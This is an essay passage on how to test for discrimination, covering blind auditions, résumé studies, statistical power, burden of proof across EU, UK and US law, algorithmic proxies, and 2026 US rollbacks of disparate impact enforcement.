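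The semifinal result isn't necessarily evidence against discrimination. Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries who could see the players may have deliberately advanced women at that stage. If so, sex influenced the juries' decisions both for and against women. Goldin and Rouse acknowledge the large standard errors and the contrary result in their abstract. The design was very good, but there were too few auditions to settle much.

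Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, found that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when they used screens as when they didn't. They knew who was hired but not who auditioned, so part of the difference may reflect more Asian applicants. They argue that musicians who expect a fair hearing are more willing to pay for the trip, so less discrimination, or at least less fear of it, could have led more of them to apply.

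### Résumés without names

A listener can tell little about a musician's sex or race from a few minutes of Mozart, but a résumé without a name may still list a historically Black university, a women's college or a church youth group. In 2018 Reuters reported that an experimental Amazon recruiting program had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", a penalty that deleting applicants' names would not have prevented.

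An experiment that removes names from résumés and finds no change in who gets an interview is hard to interpret, because the employer may never have cared about race, or the rest of the résumé may have revealed it. A study that *swaps* names avoids this problem, because the rest of the résumé is the same for both applicants.

Hiding names can also remove favourable treatment. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* cites a trial in which removing identifying details made women less likely to reach the shortlist. The trial involved more than 2,000 managers in the Australian Public Service, according to Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019). The test succeeded in showing that sex affected the managers' choices, but blind shortlisting would have worked against an employer who adopted it to help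 women.

Blinding sometimes hides several things at once. When the committee that allocates time on the Hubble Space Telescope stopped seeing who had written each proposal, women had a higher success rate than men for the first time in 18 years of records, Flam writes. But more time also went to researchers at lesser-known institutions. The reviewers could no longer judge by reputation or sex, and we can't tell from the overall result how much each had mattered.

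### Why finding no gap proves less

Suppose a résumé study finds that employers prefer Greg to Jamal. If the researchers assigned the names at random and sent enough applications, we can be confident that the names affected these employers' decisions. Mossé and colleagues identify two assumptions we need in order to conclude that the employers discriminated by race. The first is that the effect of the name is a fair guide to the effect of race. The conflicting cues raised the problem of consistency for this assumption. The second is that we ought to compare the treatment of the people who could have sent the two résumés.

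Those people may be unusual. Greg's résumé might be typical of white applicants, while few Black applicants have attended the schools listed on Jamal's. This doesn't matter if we believe a Black graduate of a mostly white school should get the same response as a white graduate of that school. Most people believe this, so the second assumption is easy to defend in an ordinary résumé study.

Someone who finds no gap must assume much more to conclude that there is no discrimination. Employers who treat Black and white graduates of mostly white schools alike might still rate applicants from the schools that most Black students attend lower. Mossé and colleagues point out that, to rule out discrimination, a tester would have to examine *every* group whose treatment matters.

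The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described three practical obstacles in 2022. One is low statistical power, which makes a study likely to miss a real effect. Suppose employers call back 10 per cent of white applicants and 9 per cent of Black ones. A study the size of Bertrand and Mullainathan's, with 2,435 résumés in each group, would find a statistically significant gap only about 22 per cent of the time. To find it 80 per cent of the time, researchers would need roughly 13,500 résumés in each group.

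Small gaps can also add up. If a career has ten hurdles and women have 98 per cent of men's chance of clearing each, women clear all ten at 82 per cent of men's rate. A study of any one hurdle would probably not detect the gap there.

Finally, the discrimination may happen at a stage the test doesn't reach, such as the interview. Even blind auditions have this weakness. Fang and O'Flaherty describe a 2014 opening at the Metropolitan Opera's orchestra, which has used screens in every round since 1983. Of the 208 people who sent résumés, only 67 played in the preliminary round, so the other 141 left the process before a screen was used.

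Researchers can make a null result more useful by reporting the largest gap consistent with their data. With 2,435 résumés in each group and equal callback rates of about 10 per cent, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.7 percentage points. Such a result would be good evidence against a gap of 3 points among those employers, but almost no evidence against a gap of 1 point.

### Who has to prove what

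A positive result is often enough to require an explanation from the employer, even if it does not prove discrimination. Under the EU's equal treatment directives, for example, once the complainant has supplied *prima facie* evidence of discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none.

The complainant's evidence doesn't have to include a comparator. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. The European Court of Justice held that such statements could support a presumption of discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward. The firm could rebut the presumption by showing that it did not hire that way in practice.

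This division of labour makes sense because the employer usually has the information. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid women less than men on average, and employees could not see how it calculated individual pay supplements. The court required the company to show that its system was fair. *Meister* (2012) set a limit by holding that a rejected applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, though a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything.

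British tribunals apply a similar rule, but a single comparison is rarely enough. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in sex and a difference in treatment do not by themselves shift the burden of proof. So if the university had given tenure to one man with 12 papers, Clara would still need other evidence. Hundreds of matched pairs could provide that evidence, because they would make luck an unlikely explanation.

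In the United States, the burden of persuasion generally stays with the employee. Once she has raised a presumption of discrimination, the employer only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason, and she must then convince the court that discrimination was the real reason. An employee with the same test result could therefore win in Europe and lose in the United States if the court found both sides' explanations equally likely.

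Algorithms make it harder for a complainant to raise a presumption, because she may not know what the program considered. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, while a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself. They propose letting her ask the model a limited number of her own "what if" questions. Clara could then run the switch test on her own file, if the program had an entry for sex.

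### When a substitute counts as the attribute

Many programs have no such entry, so they pass the switch test automatically. Lawyers have usually treated bias in these programs as indirect discrimination, which the employer may be able to justify. But Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some substitutes are so closely tied to a protected attribute that using them is direct discrimination.

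The British precedent is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). A council let people of pensionable age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but women could draw a state pension at 60 and men only at 65, so only Mr James had to pay. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that this was direct discrimination, even though the council had no wish to favour women, because the pension age itself depended on sex.

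By this reasoning, a program that rejects anyone who has taken maternity leave discriminates directly, whatever its designers intended. A program that prefers certain postcodes probably doesn't, even if race and postcode are strongly correlated, because people of every race live both inside and outside those postcodes. The difficult case is a program that combines dozens of innocent-looking features and in effect predicts sex with 99 per cent accuracy. British courts have looked for an exact correspondence between the substitute and the attribute, which this program narrowly misses. It would be strange if a 1 per cent error rate made an otherwise unjustifiable wrong justifiable, but any lower threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

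American courts care more about why the employer used the substitute. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company dismissed a 62-year-old a few weeks before he would have qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because the pension depended on years of service and a younger worker could have just as many. The Court left open a claim against an employer who targets people close to a pension *because* they are likely to be old.

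A tester who accepts that a feature is a substitute for the protected attribute, A, changes that feature too instead of holding it fixed. An auditor would then switch "maternity leave" along with "woman" and hold only the papers constant. The comparison is still the standard one, but a legal judgement has determined what belongs to A.

### Doing without a comparator

Goldberg thinks American courts rely on comparators far too much and have turned a useful kind of evidence into part of the definition of discrimination, although no statute requires this. In one case, Wendy Norville, a disabled Black nurse, showed that her hospital had found suitable work for two disabled white nurses but not for her. She lost because she did not persuade the court that she and the white nurses worked under the same standards and had behaved similarly. In another, the trial judge rejected 24 proposed comparators.

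The problem is worse for people who allege discrimination based on a combination of attributes. A Black woman might be compared with a white man, a white woman or a Black man. If her employer readily promotes white women and Black men but never promotes Black women, a comparison by sex alone or race alone may show no discrimination. A résumé study can address this by including fictitious applicants from all four groups, but an employee can only compare herself with the colleagues she has.

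Goldberg would have judges look at the whole context, as they already do in cases about harassment and stereotypes. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), partners at an accounting firm complained that Ann Hopkins was too aggressive, and one advised her to dress more femininely and wear make-up. The trial court found no comparators, yet the Supreme Court accepted that such remarks could be evidence of sex discrimination. Goldberg also suggests allowing hypothetical comparators, as European law does.

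She is right that the lack of a suitable colleague should not end a case. But the remarks about Hopkins mattered because they suggested that the partners would have judged a man differently. Context can serve as evidence in place of a comparator, but the question is still whether the person would have been treated differently if only the protected attribute had changed.

Some legislatures have tried to remove the comparison from the definition of direct discrimination. Since 2010 the Australian state of Victoria has defined it as treating someone "unfavourably" because of an attribute, rather than less favourably than somebody else. Campbell and Smith (2015), in *Direct Discrimination without a Comparator?*, ask whether this works. On the most common reading, treatment is unfavourable if it sets back a person's interests, which requires no comparator. But many legitimate decisions also set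 back a person's interests, such as sentencing a burglar to prison.

One Australian tribunal tried a narrower reading, asking whether the complainant had received less than she could reasonably have expected. Campbell and Smith conclude that the right reading depends on what makes discrimination wrong. If the wrong lies in treating people unequally, as the legal philosopher John Gardner thought, a comparator is needed after all, but it might not be if the wrong lies in something else.

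Even under the broad reading, a complainant must show both that the treatment was unfavourable and that it happened because of the protected attribute. Clara could easily show that refusing her tenure was unfavourable. She would still have to show that the university did it because of her sex, and the obvious way to start is to ask how it would have treated a man with 12 papers.

### American enforcement in 2026

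In the United States, tests of direct discrimination have become more important because the federal government has largely stopped pursuing the alternative. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that opposed disparate impact rules and asked agencies not to enforce them, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination* recounts. The agencies have since been removing the rules themselves:

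- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding the disparate impact part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department followed in July. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reports that it will no longer treat a school policy that falls more heavily on one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.
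- The Federal Trade Commission cut back its own use of disparate impact in August, according to Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines for employers, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The effect differs between schools and workplaces. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so no agency can repeal it. Workers can still sue, though with less help from the government. The school rules were made under Title VI, a different part of the Civil Rights Act. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue to enforce disparate impact rules made under Title VI. Only the government could enforce them, and it has now given up the Education Department's rules.

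School discipline shows how far the standard comparison can replace the department's old rule. Black pupils are more likely than others to be suspended or expelled, and under the old rule the department could ask a school to justify a policy that produced such a gap. A test of direct discrimination instead compares Black and white pupils with the same disciplinary record. A head who treats equal records equally will pass this test, and the gap will remain, even if teachers write up Black pupils more harshly. The same problem arises with the prosecutor who relies on biased police reports.

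The remedy is to test the teachers as well. In *Two Strikes* (2015), the psychologists Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt had teachers read about a pupil who had misbehaved twice, changing only the pupil's name. After the second incident, teachers thought a pupil with a typically Black name deserved more severe discipline. An experiment like this can find different treatment at the point where the record begins. It can't help if the school applies a harsh rule to everyone equally but the rule falls mainly on Black pupils. The complaint is then about the rule, since nobody has treated one pupil worse than another because of race.
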